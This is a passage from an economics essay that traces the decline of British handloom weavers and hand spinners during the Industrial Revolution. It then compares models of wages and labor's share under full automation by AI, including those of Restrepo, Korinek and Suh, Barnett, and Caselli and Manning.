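| Improved versions, by about 1820 | 65 | equal |
| Roberts's loom, 1822 | 76 | 1.2 times |
| 1836 | 100 | 1.5 times |
| 1842 | 130 | 2 times |
| 1860 | 200 | 3 times |

Other writers give the power loom a much larger advantage than Allen does. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian David Landes, who put it at up to 7.5 to 1 by the mid-1820s, and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* says one power loom outproduced 10 to 20 handweavers. By Allen's figures, a woman running two power looms through a long factory day in the 1820s made only about three times as much cloth as a good handloom weaver. His estimates are easier to check because he ties each speed to a particular loom design. The gap would be wider for a handloom weaver who was slow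 or worked short days.

### Why so many weavers stayed

By 1820 a handloom weaver earned less than a factory worker, yet the number of weavers didn't start to fall until after 1831. Landes thought the weavers were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. A weaver at home chose his own hours and worked alongside his family. Many people associated factories with the orphans whom early mill owners had used as cheap labor, and taking a factory job meant a loss of status.

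The weavers also had few other jobs open to them. Cotton mills had only about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820, and mill owners preferred to hire women and children, whose wages were lower and who were easier to control. Machines already did most of the spinning, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to employ large numbers of men. Factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's mills.

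Weavers probably stayed in the trade more because they lacked other jobs than because of pride. Between 1831 and 1839, cotton factories added about 72,000 workers while the number of handloom weavers fell by 105,000. If pride had been the main obstacle, more weavers should have stayed when factory work became easier to find. But the totals don't show whether weavers moved to the mills themselves or died in the trade while their children went. The totals may also be wrong. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, an investigator who reported in 1840 was surprised to find almost as many cotton handlooms as ever.

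Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so weavers tried to make up for lower rates by producing more. By the 1830s, weavers who had once worked four days a week were working six days of 14 to 16 hours. In an 1834 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker said that poverty forced parents to put children to the loom at eight to ten years old. Each family had good reason to produce more, but together they increased the supply of cloth and helped push rates down further.

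Low pay kept handlooms competitive with power looms, much as falling horse prices slowed the spread of the tractor. This let the weavers keep working for longer, but not on better terms. Families near the Lancashire town of Colne had about 47 shillings a week left after paying for their looms and related costs in 1814, and less than 8 shillings in 1833.

English bootmakers later had an easier time than the weavers when machines took over their trade. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) excerpts a study that followed the trade through census records from 1851 to 1911. About 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, but established bootmakers rarely lost their work. The old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. Handloom weaving, by contrast, had kept attracting newcomers well after its pay began to fall.

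### Weaving did not absorb most of the hand spinners

Machines replaced the women who spun yarn at home before they replaced the weavers. Many economists of the time thought this had done little harm, because the boom in weaving gave displaced spinners other work. Acemoglu and Johnson largely agree in the case of cotton, and many former spinners did become weavers.

Across the country as a whole, weaving and factory work are unlikely to have absorbed most of the hand spinners who lost their work. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. Cotton weaving added only about 132,000 workers between 1788 and 1820, many of them men. The new textile factories still employed less than 1% of the population in 1851,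 and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The largest was a survey of parishes by the Poor Law Commission, which was investigating poverty in the early 1830s. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Schneider also compared places that appeared both in this survey and in a traveler's reports from around 1770. In the earlier reports, women could find work in all of these places, and more than 40% of the places had spinning work. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

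These sources can't establish how many women lost their living to machines alone. Demand for farm workers was also falling in some areas, as Humphries and Schneider acknowledge, but several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. According to Humphries and Schneider, factory spinning paid about twice as much as hand spinning had, but the new jobs helped little because the mills were in a few districts far from most of the women, needed fewer workers, and required different skills. A woman whose husband worked on a farm in Suffolk couldn't easily take a job in Lancashire.

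Spinners had little bargaining power. They worked in scattered homes and often faced a single powerful yarn merchant. Much of their unemployment went unnoticed because they depended on a husband's wage after losing their work. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780 and did nothing.

### What the weavers asked for, and what they got

Weavers were better organized than spinners, but the law left them few ways to apply pressure. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and until 1824 the Combination Acts made it a crime for workers to join together to demand higher pay. Employers often combined against workers without interference from the authorities.

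Weavers mainly asked for a legal minimum wage. In May 1808 the politician George Rose introduced a bill to provide one. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that he did not believe in the principle but was acting for suffering workers, and that employers had also consented. Parliament did not pass the bill. When weavers petitioned again in February 1809, Hansard records that another member, Davies Giddy, called a minimum wage the "most ruinous principle" a country could adopt. Opinion had hardened since 1795, when the Commons gave a more general minimum wage bill a sympathetic hearing.

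Weavers won the right to take pay disputes to arbitrators under laws of 1800 and 1804, but both laws failed, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. In 1844, as The Spectator reported, 5,000 people from the Lancashire town of Leigh were still complaining that employers evaded the arbitration law.

Strikes brought brief gains. Weavers struck around Manchester in 1808, after the failure of Rose's bill, and across Lancashire in 1818. Some employers promised higher rates each time, but the increases didn't last. Courts jailed leaders of the 1818 strike. A weaving family's earnings near Colne rose from 24 shillings in 1817 to 29 in 1818, then fell to 25 the next year. Near Oldham pay kept rising through 1819. Better trade may have caused these rises, and by 1826 pay in both places was no higher than in 1817.

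In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay. Cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18 people and injuring hundreds, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The protest won the weavers nothing at the time, and the government responded with more repression.

In 1823 some weavers instead asked for compensation. They accepted that machinery benefited the country but said it was taking away their living. According to Hansard, one member of Parliament replied that they had raised "a question of great extent and difficulty". Like the losers from free trade whom Brynjolfsson describes, they got no compensation.

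The reform of 1832 gave more middle-class men the vote but left out nearly all weavers. Their allies still persuaded the Commons to hold inquiries into their condition in 1834 and 1835. One ally, the mill owner and politician John Fielden, proposed a minimum wage again. In a July 1835 debate recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom weavers*, a speaker argued that weavers wanted only "the same degree of protection given to all other classes". This was a fair point, since landowners still had tariffs on imported grain, which made bread more expensive. Hansard shows that by May 1837 the weavers' main advocate, John Maxwell, was asking only for a law to publish the prices paid for weaving. A royal commission that finished in 1841 did not recommend a minimum wage either. The inquiries did very little for the weavers, though they provided much of what historians know about them.

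From 1838 many weavers supported Chartism, a mass movement for votes for all men and other political reforms. Parliament rejected the movement's main petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. Parliament later granted most of its demands, but large numbers of urban workers didn't get the vote until 1867, by which time handloom weaving had almost disappeared from the cotton trade.

Political exclusion made the weavers easy to refuse, but a minimum wage might not have saved them. Allen's calculations suggest that higher pay for handloom weavers would have made power looms profitable even at lower speeds. A minimum wage in 1808 might have helped for some years, because there were few power looms and employers were undercutting one another. By the 1830s, it would probably have moved the work to the mills sooner. Compensation would have been more useful because it wouldn't have depended on demand for handwoven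 cloth.

### Ricardo changes his mind about machinery

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, had believed machinery helped workers. He told Parliament in 1819 that it "did not lessen the demand for labour". In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to his main book, the *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and said his opinion had changed considerably.

Ricardo illustrated his new argument with an owner who spends £13,000 a year on workers. They produce £15,000 worth of goods, leaving him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine. After that, the business produces only £7,500 worth of goods, which covers the same £2,000 profit and leaves £5,500 to pay workers. The owner's profit is unchanged, so he has no reason to refuse the machine, but the money available for wages has fallen by more than half. Ricardo expected that higher productivity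 could eventually lead to more saving and more jobs, but he no longer thought that workers were sure to gain.

Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819, served on a committee on poor relief, and would have heard about their distress. In 1817 he had rejected a similar argument by another economist, John Barton, which suggests that events influenced him more than theory did. The explanation is plausible, but Acemoglu and Johnson have found no statement by Ricardo that confirms it.

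The period is their main evidence for the two conditions mentioned earlier: new tasks or new demand for workers, and enough power for workers to claim a share. Britain met neither condition in the 1810s. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, unions and voting rights expanded, and wages rose with productivity.

The case for the economic condition is stronger than for the political one. Weavers had no votes or legal unions in the 1790s either, but merchants needed them, and their scarcity was enough to make their pay rise sharply, at least for a time. New tasks and workers' rights both spread in the second half of the nineteenth century, so their effects are hard to separate in the British record. Political power may have mattered more for hours, safety and child labor, which market demand did less to improve. It might also have secured the weavers some compensation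 once they were no longer scarce.

### Engels' pause and its critics

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that British workers as a whole, not just the weavers, did badly for several decades. He estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and the share going to profits doubled. Wages later grew faster than output. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

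Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks Allen overstates the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages. He estimates that output per worker rose 39% from 1780 to 1840, and notes that Allen's own price index implies an 18% rise in real wages. He also objects to how Allen calculated labor's share. If the price of cloth halves while bread costs the same, a cloth worker who spends an unchanged wage on bread is no better off, but the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay that wage. Labor's share should therefore be calculated using the prices of what the country produced, rather than the cost of living, which is the right measure for workers' living standards. With this correction and newer data, Crafts finds that labor's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and that profits also gained share, at the expense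 of landowners.

Other estimates are more favorable to workers. Crafts reports that real wages rose 46.5% from 1780 to 1840 by Gregory Clark's estimate, and 35% by Humphries and Weisdorf's. Allen, Crafts, and Acemoglu and Johnson all prefer the estimates of slower growth. Britain's population was also growing very fast, which would normally have pushed wages down. In *The Race between Population and Technology*, Crafts and Mills (2020) estimate that before 1760 the population could grow by only 0.4% a year without lowering real wages, but afterwards it could grow by 1.5%. Technology may have helped workers as a group mainly by preventing their wages from falling.

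The evidence that wages grew slowly until about 1830 is fairly good, but it is still unclear whether labor's share of income fell. On any of these estimates, a weaver was much poorer in 1830 than in 1806.

### More textile jobs, but not for the same people

Cheap cloth also created work. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) studied two centuries of American data and found that jobs in textiles, steel and cars grew for many decades, and in cotton textiles for a century or more, while machines were making each worker more productive. The reason was the scale effect. Most people owned little clothing at first, so they bought much more when cloth became cheaper. Once they had most of the cloth they wanted, further automation reduced employment.

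Employment in British cotton rose less steadily. In Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, factory workers and handloom weavers together numbered 274,000 in 1806 and 427,000 in 1831. The total fell to 330,000 by 1847, as handloom weaving lost jobs faster than the mills added them, then recovered to 455,000 by 1862. These totals support Bessen's point about demand, but they leave out the hand spinners who had lost their work earlier and count a well-paid weaver of 1806 the same as a child in a mill.

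A study from Japan shows how jobs can disappear even when the firms that buy the machines don't cut any. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) examines 1,317 silk-weaving factories that operated in Fukui at some point between 1904 and 1914. Power looms were rare there in 1904, but by 1914 more than 70% of operating factories had them. The study compares factories that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village that had not. The adopters kept about as many female weavers as before, hired more male mechanics, and raised the pay of both by roughly 10%. The women went from working a loom by hand to supplying thread, repairing breaks, and watching two or more machines.

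Across the whole industry, however, the number of women working fell by 20% to 30%. Factories with low wages and low productivity lost customers and workers to the new mills and closed. A study of only the adopters would have missed these losses. A study of only the firms that use AI could miss job losses in the same way, if those firms keep all their staff while their competitors go out of business.

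The women who stayed produced two to three times as much cloth, but employers cut the rate per piece to about half, so weekly pay rose only a little. Kawaguchi and colleagues attribute the small increase partly to the lack of other employers nearby. The women kept their jobs because their work was useful alongside the machines, but they received little of the value the machines added.

### One trade and all labor

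The handloom weavers lost their bargaining power while other kinds of work kept their value. Allen estimates that by the mid-nineteenth century, building laborers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as handloom weavers. A weaver's son who went into building escaped the collapse in weavers' wages, even if his father was too old or too poor to follow. In terms of the wage formula used earlier, the power loom lowered the cost of replacing a weaver but had much less effect on what people could earn in other trades.

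AI that could do most jobs would lower pay both in workers' current jobs and in the jobs they could move to. Spinners had a limited version of this problem. Those who took up weaving earned good pay for about a generation, and then that trade collapsed too.

After the weavers had lost most of their leverage, other British workers could still withhold their labor, and they went on to win legal unions and the vote. If all workers lost their leverage at once, no group would be left to win rights that others could later share.

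Ricardo wrote in a private letter of June 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". He had no practical reason to worry about this, because a power loom could only weave cloth.

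## What happens to wages when machines can do every task?

Ricardo imagined machines that could do every task people do for pay. Economists call this full automation, and several have built models of it. In nearly all of these models, labor's share of income falls, usually toward zero. Their predictions about wages differ, mainly because economists make different assumptions about what stays scarce once labor no longer is.

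### More machines can raise wages while labor's share falls

The simplest models have two inputs, labor and capital, where capital means everything from buildings to computers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write output as

Y = A(αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labor, A overall productivity and α the weight on capital. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If competition sets pay at the marginal product of labor, labor's share of income is (1 − α) ÷ (α(K/L)^ρ + 1 − α).

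Suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input, with α at 0.4 and A at 1. Output is 1, the wage is 0.60 and labor's share is 60%. Its capital then increases to ten units.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.46 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 60% |
| 2 | 3.48 | 1.12 | 32% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.60 | 0.60 | 13% |

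When σ is below 1, the new machines are of little use without people to run them, so employers bid up wages faster than output grows. When σ is above 1, machines can add a lot of output by themselves, and most of the gain goes to their owners. But the wage doesn't fall in any row. Even when machines and workers are perfect substitutes, it stays at 0.60, because the output a worker adds doesn't depend on the number of machines. Predicting falling wages requires another assumption, such as a scarce third input.

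Autor and Kausik estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. The US labor share still fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Growth in capital can't explain this decline if σ is below 1, so something else must have changed, such as technology moving tasks from people to machines. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because output grew more than enough to offset it. They warn that this reasoning assumes competition, and that wages fall if employers use market power to reduce labor's share.

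Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and machines are a poor guide to full automation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity between labor and AI is well above standard estimates, but those estimates describe technology that still needed people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) explains why the elasticity would change. Today, if capital kept growing but the workforce didn't, output would approach a ceiling because factories need people to operate them. Once machines can make everything, including more machines, the ceiling disappears. This requires an elasticity above 1, so labor's share of income shrinks as machines accumulate.

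### Restrepo's model: a worker is worth the compute they save

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models pay under full automation. In the model, either people or computers can do any kind of work. If L people and Q units of compute go into a task, the amount of work done is L + Q/a, where a is the compute needed to match one person.

Restrepo assumes that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a finite amount of compute will eventually be enough to replace a person at any task, and that the total amount of compute, Q, will keep growing without limit. For physical work, Q stands for a bundle of compute and energy that can also run robots. Where customers prefer a human, Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute would win them over. That is doubtful for human-intrinsic goods, which buyers value partly because a human provides them.

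To see how the model works, imagine an economy that produces only clinic visits, each of which takes one unit of paperwork and one unit of nursing. Each of its 100 workers can do one unit of either job in a day. Computers need 1 unit of compute to do a unit of paperwork and, with robots attached, 10 units to do a unit of nursing. The economy has 1,200 units of compute.

People have a comparative advantage in nursing, but the economy can provide more visits if computers do some of the nursing too. If people do all the nursing and computers do only paperwork, the economy provides 100 visits a day and leaves 1,100 units of compute unused. It can provide 200 visits a day if computers do 100 units of nursing and all 200 units of paperwork, while people do the other 100 units of nursing.

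Comparative advantage still determines which job people should do, but it doesn't keep machines out of that job. Machine output keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so if essential work such as nursing were left to people alone, the economy would produce more and more paperwork but no more nursing. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's original trade theory never required both countries to specialize. Computers are like a country much larger than its trading partner, which makes both goods and sets their relative price.

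In Restrepo's terms, nursing and paperwork are both bottleneck work. Output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples for the real economy include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science and national security. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. As examples, Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

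In the model, computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because enough people are available to do it that its pay is too low to justify using compute instead.

Once computers can do both jobs and there is enough compute, the number of clinic visits is (Q + 10 × 100)/11, where Q is total compute. The 100 workers now count as 1,000 extra units of compute, because each saves 10 units by nursing. Extra compute used to be useless without an extra nurse, but now each extra unit adds 1/11 of a visit by itself. Each worker adds 10/11 of a visit, or about 0.91, which is the wage in a competitive market.

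| Units of compute | Visits a day | Wage, in visits | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 200 | 0.91 | 45% |
| 12,000 | 1,182 | 0.91 | 7.7% |
| 120,000 | 11,000 | 0.91 | 0.8% |

A nurse's wage doesn't fall to zero, because a clinic that replaces a nurse has to take 10 units of compute from something else. But no clinic will pay a nurse more than those 10 units are worth. In the general model this cap applies to everyone, and people in supplementary work that computers don't do earn less than the cap.

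In Restrepo's model, the cap on wages can rise if AI also does scientific research, because each unit of compute then produces more over time. If compute grows by 30% a year and the parameter for how quickly new ideas get harder to find is 3, his formulas imply that technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 40%. Wages also grow by 10%, since the compute that a worker saves becomes more valuable. Workers would get richer quickly, but their share of income would shrink toward zero because wages grow more slowly than output.

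### How small labor's share could get

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income can't exceed workers' share of total computing capacity, where each worker counts as the compute needed to replace them. Suppose there are 4 billion workers and replacing each one takes 10^16 operations per second. Together they count as 4×10^25 operations per second. If machines also provide 4×10^25, labor gets at most half of total income. If machines provide 10^28, labor gets at most 0.4%.

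Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers have a peak capacity of about 10^21 operations per second, and that the long-run limit could be as high as 10^54. Compute would have to double about 15 times from 10^21 to match the workers, and another eight times to reduce their share to 0.4%.

The weakest number here is the compute per worker. It comes from estimates for the human brain, which range from 10^16 to 10^18. At 10^18, labor's share could still be as high as 29% when machines provide 10^28, and would fall to 0.4% only at 10^30. But the model should use the compute needed to do a person's job, which may be very different. A payroll program uses a tiny fraction of the compute in a clerk's brain, while a robot that can look after a toddler might need far more than anyone expects. We can't tell from these estimates when labor's share would collapse, but they make it plausible that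 it would if compute kept growing for long enough and could replace everyone.

### Could people simply opt out?

Restrepo also argues that full automation can't leave workers as a group worse off than they would be without AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without it. Suppose a representative 1% of the workforce moved there and produced things the old way. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, they would produce output worth 1% of the old economy's total wages. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market is 1% of total wages in the economy with AI. If total wages had fallen below the old level, the move would therefore raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so wages can't have fallen.

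This holds in the clinic economy. Without any compute, 50 of the 100 workers would do paperwork and 50 would nurse, producing 50 visits, or 0.50 per worker. With AI, each worker earns 0.91, so nobody would want to move to the zone.

But the comparison is with an economy that has no compute, and people care more about what they earn now. Suppose computers with 1,200 units of compute can do paperwork, but nursing cannot yet be automated. All 100 workers nurse, the economy produces 100 visits, and spare compute is worth nothing, so each worker earns the value of one visit. Once robots can nurse too, output doubles and the wage falls from 1.00 to 0.91 visits. If robots needed only 1 unit of compute for a unit of nursing, the wage would fall to 0.50, the same as before computers, and Restrepo's claim would still be true.

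Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the tasks that required the most expertise. They also doubt the assumption of constant returns, because growth may depend on materials, such as rare earth minerals, that neither labor nor compute can create.

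### A worked case with scarce land

Restrepo concedes that the argument breaks down if the economy depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. A simple example shows how badly it breaks down. Output is (labor + robots)^0.7 × land^0.3, and a robot does exactly what a worker does. The economy starts with one unit of labor and one unit of land, and then 99 robots are added.

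| | No robots | 99 robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1.00 | 25.1 |
| Wage | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Income of the robots' owners | 0 | 17.4 |
| Land rent | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Labor share | 70% | 0.7% |

Output rises 25-fold and the wage falls by 75%. Each worker or robot now has a hundredth as much land as each worker had before, so each adds much less to output.

Moving to a zone without robots wouldn't raise the worker's wage. To produce 1.00 as before, the worker would need the whole unit of land, which now rents for 7.5. At best, the worker could rent a hundredth of it, produce 0.25, pay 0.08 in rent and keep 0.18, the same as the wage outside. The zone could restore the old wage only if it got cheap land, which would cost the landowner a lot.

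Restrepo replies that AI could also increase the supply of land and energy. If usable land grew 100-fold along with the number of workers and robots, the wage would return to 0.70. He adds that wages and land rent together would rise in any case. In this example they rise from 1.00 to about 7.7, so a worker who owned the land would be far better off, but a worker who rented would not receive the land rent.

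The size of the effect depends on the scarce resource's share of total income. If that share is 30%, as in the example, having 100 times as many workers and robots cuts the wage by 75%. At 10%, the cut is 37%, and at 5%, it is 21%. Because natural resources currently receive a fairly small share of income, Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's. That is a good reason to doubt that land will push wages down soon, but a weaker one for an economy with hundreds of times as many machines. The formula above keeps land's share fixed at 30%, but the share would rise if nothing could easily replace land.

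*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses the same mechanism to predict a worse outcome. It starts from the poverty of most societies before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew but land didn't, and wages fell to subsistence level. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because people starved and the number of workers fell. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor, since the minimum cost of labor becomes the cost of running a machine.

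In the land economy, suppose a person needs 0.30 to survive and a robot needs 0.05 to run. If only people worked, their numbers could grow about 17-fold before the wage fell to 0.30 and growth stopped. With robots, the total number of workers and robots could reach about 6,600 times the original workforce, and the wage would fall to 0.05, which is too little for a person to live on.

In the near term, Barnett worries more about infrastructure than land, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. If millions of AI workers were added without new factories or roads, each would add little output. But AI could also help build factories and invent better technology, and Barnett thinks this might keep wages rising for many years. He argues that invention must slow down in the long run, because productivity growth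 of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Physical limits are a convincing reason to expect growth to end at some point, but they are almost no help in predicting the next 20 years, so his 20-year estimate depends mostly on the infrastructure argument. He also distinguishes wages from living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. Whether people would get that income depends on ownership and redistribution.

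### Why the models disagree about wages

The strongest optimistic result comes from Caselli and Manning (2017), who show in *Robot Arithmetic* that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Some workers can still lose, but everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations.

The reasoning is that firms pay out all their income, so total wages equal output minus the cost of materials and capital. New technology lets the same inputs produce more. Investors can always build more capital, so competition among them holds its return at the going interest rate and they can't keep the gain. The gain goes to labor, the one input that nobody can produce more of.

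Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces a version of this result to the economist Herbert Simon, who said wages could fall only if new technology made capital so scarce that interest rates rose sharply. Caselli and Manning see no obvious reason why that would happen, but they name two other exceptions. The gains could go to the owners of a scarce material instead of to workers, or robots could become identical to people, in which case labor would no longer be a fixed input. They say their model can't describe how an economy would reach that point. Their result is therefore good evidence that ordinary automation doesn't have to impoverish workers, but it provides almost no evidence about full automation.

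In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the case that Caselli and Manning leave out. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the simplest first. At first wages rise, because capital does more and people concentrate on the remaining tasks. But as machines take over more tasks, people crowd into those that are left. If one unit of capital does the work of one person, labor stops being scarce when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. That is 50% of tasks if there is as much capital as labor, and 91% if there is ten times as much.

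Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. More capital delays the collapse, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment and simulate four versions of it.

| Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- |
| The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, forever | They rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
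| Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, after which many hard tasks remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. With Korinek and Suh's settings, the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.50. The yearly return on capital, after wear and tear, rises from about 6% to 40%, so this is a very large case of Simon's exception.

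The final wage of 0.50 is exactly what workers in this model would earn if there had never been any automation. Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is therefore compatible with Restrepo's claim that full automation leaves workers no worse off than having no AI. Korinek and Suh measure the fall from today's wage, while Restrepo compares the final wage with what workers would earn without AI. For someone with a mortgage, today's wage is the more relevant comparison.

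How far wages would fall is much less certain. Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of the final wage level misguided because it depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for workers. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth. With constant returns to scale, the wage stays the same if population and equipment grow in proportion. The wage rises if a robot takes a lot of capital to build compared with the equipment a worker uses, and falls if it takes little.

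Wages can also fall because investors move money from tools that people use to machines that run without workers, as in the model of horses and workers described earlier. Trammell agrees that this can happen even with constant returns, and that whether it does depends on how fast each kind of technology improves. He says economists tend to overlook this possibility, while people without training in economics tend to assume that cheap robots must mean low wages.

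In Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (2021), labor's share of income falls to zero even if technology never improves, because capital accumulates and people don't. The main requirement is that robots can make more robots at a limited cost without human help. In their simplest example, this is possible only if a robot does more than half as much work as a person. Below that level, robots never take over the work and labor's share stays at 50%.

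Wages could still rise without limit. If one person is worth at most 50 robots in every occupation, even when almost no people are left in it, nobody will pay a worker more than the price of 50 robots. But if for any number of robots there is always an occupation in which a person is worth more, and retraining for it stays affordable, every worker's wage eventually grows past any limit. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that a fixed amount of compute can replace anyone. His assumption seems closer to what people usually mean by full automation, since a machine can't really do a job if it takes ever more copies to match one person.

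| Model | What happens to wages | Decisive assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caselli and Manning | The average wage rises | Labor is the only input nobody can produce more of |
| Korinek and Suh | They collapse to what a unit of capital earns | Machines can eventually do even the most complex task |
| Restrepo | In total they stay at or above the level without AI, under a cap set by compute | Labor and compute are the only scarce inputs |
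| Ray and Mookherjee | They can grow forever while labor's share falls to zero | There is always a job in which a person is worth even more robots |
| Barnett | They eventually fall below subsistence cost | Land or energy stays scarce and invention slows down |
| Trammell | They could rise or fall | It depends on returns to scale and on whether tools for people keep improving |

If people stay essential for some tasks, wages still vary widely around the average. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups. The first is people whom AI can replace, whose wages fall because they compete with AI as its price keeps dropping. The second is people who build AI, whose wages grow faster than the economy. The third is people whom AI helps but can't replace, such as doctors and teachers in this model, whose wages grow at the same rate as the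 economy. A monopoly over AI would slow all these changes. The monopolist would charge more for AI, which would make workers more expensive to replace, so the wages of the first group would fall less. Under full automation, the third group disappears.

### Slow compute or sudden breakthroughs

Wages in two economies can follow very different paths to the same level. Restrepo compares a transition limited by compute with one limited by algorithms.

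When compute is the limit on automation, engineers already know how to automate a job but don't have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Employers automate the tasks that need the least compute first. Wages for people who do those tasks drift down while those workers move to other work, and then recover. Total wages rise throughout. By the time there is enough compute to automate a worker's last task, the worker's wage has already reached the value of the compute that would replace them, so it doesn't drop suddenly.

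When a lack of algorithms limits automation, compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to use it for a certain task. Once someone works out how, employers switch to machines at once and the jobs in that task disappear. Pay may jump up or down for workers who have other tasks to move to, but those who lose their last protected task always take a pay cut.

The clinic economy can follow either path. If engineers knew how to automate both jobs from the start and compute grew slowly, the wage would begin at 0.50, rise to 0.91 and never fall. If compute was plentiful but robots learned to nurse only later, the wage would first rise to 1.00. Nurses would have enormous bargaining power because they would be the only thing holding back the whole economy, but they would lose that power as soon as robots could nurse. A high wage just before full automation would therefore not mean that a job was secure,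 and workers in that position would have good reason to negotiate for something more lasting than higher pay.

Thompson and colleagues expect compute to be the limit for some tasks and algorithms for others. They give reasons to think that compute could remain a limit for a long time. Annual gains in the performance per dollar of microprocessors fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite a study of computer vision, which estimates that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

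Another of their examples is out of date. In October 2025 they pointed out that the best AI system scored only 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, while the average person scored 62%. Later systems soon scored far higher, and the best now beat that human average. This weakens the case that algorithms and compute will both improve slowly, though higher scores don't make the systems cheap enough to replace anyone.

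A temporary fall in wages could also last a long time. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, treat robots as a separate kind of capital and assume that only capital owners and skilled workers save. In their main model, real wages fall at first and recover later, possibly after generations. A recovery that slow would come too late for the people who lost their wages, as it did for the handloom weavers.

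### What the models leave out

Most of these wage models assume that competition sets pay, so workers earn the value their work adds without having to bargain. Trammell argues that some market power wouldn't change the conclusions, as long as wages stay within a fixed multiple of that value. That may be true of wages, but it doesn't address what concessions workers could force from anyone.

In Restrepo's model, when people and compute simply add up, a strike by every worker reduces output by exactly labor's share of income. With machine compute at 10^28, that is at most 0.4%. Today a general strike would reduce output by far more than labor's share, because most machines are useless without people. Restrepo uses the same comparison to explain his title. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in an AGI world.

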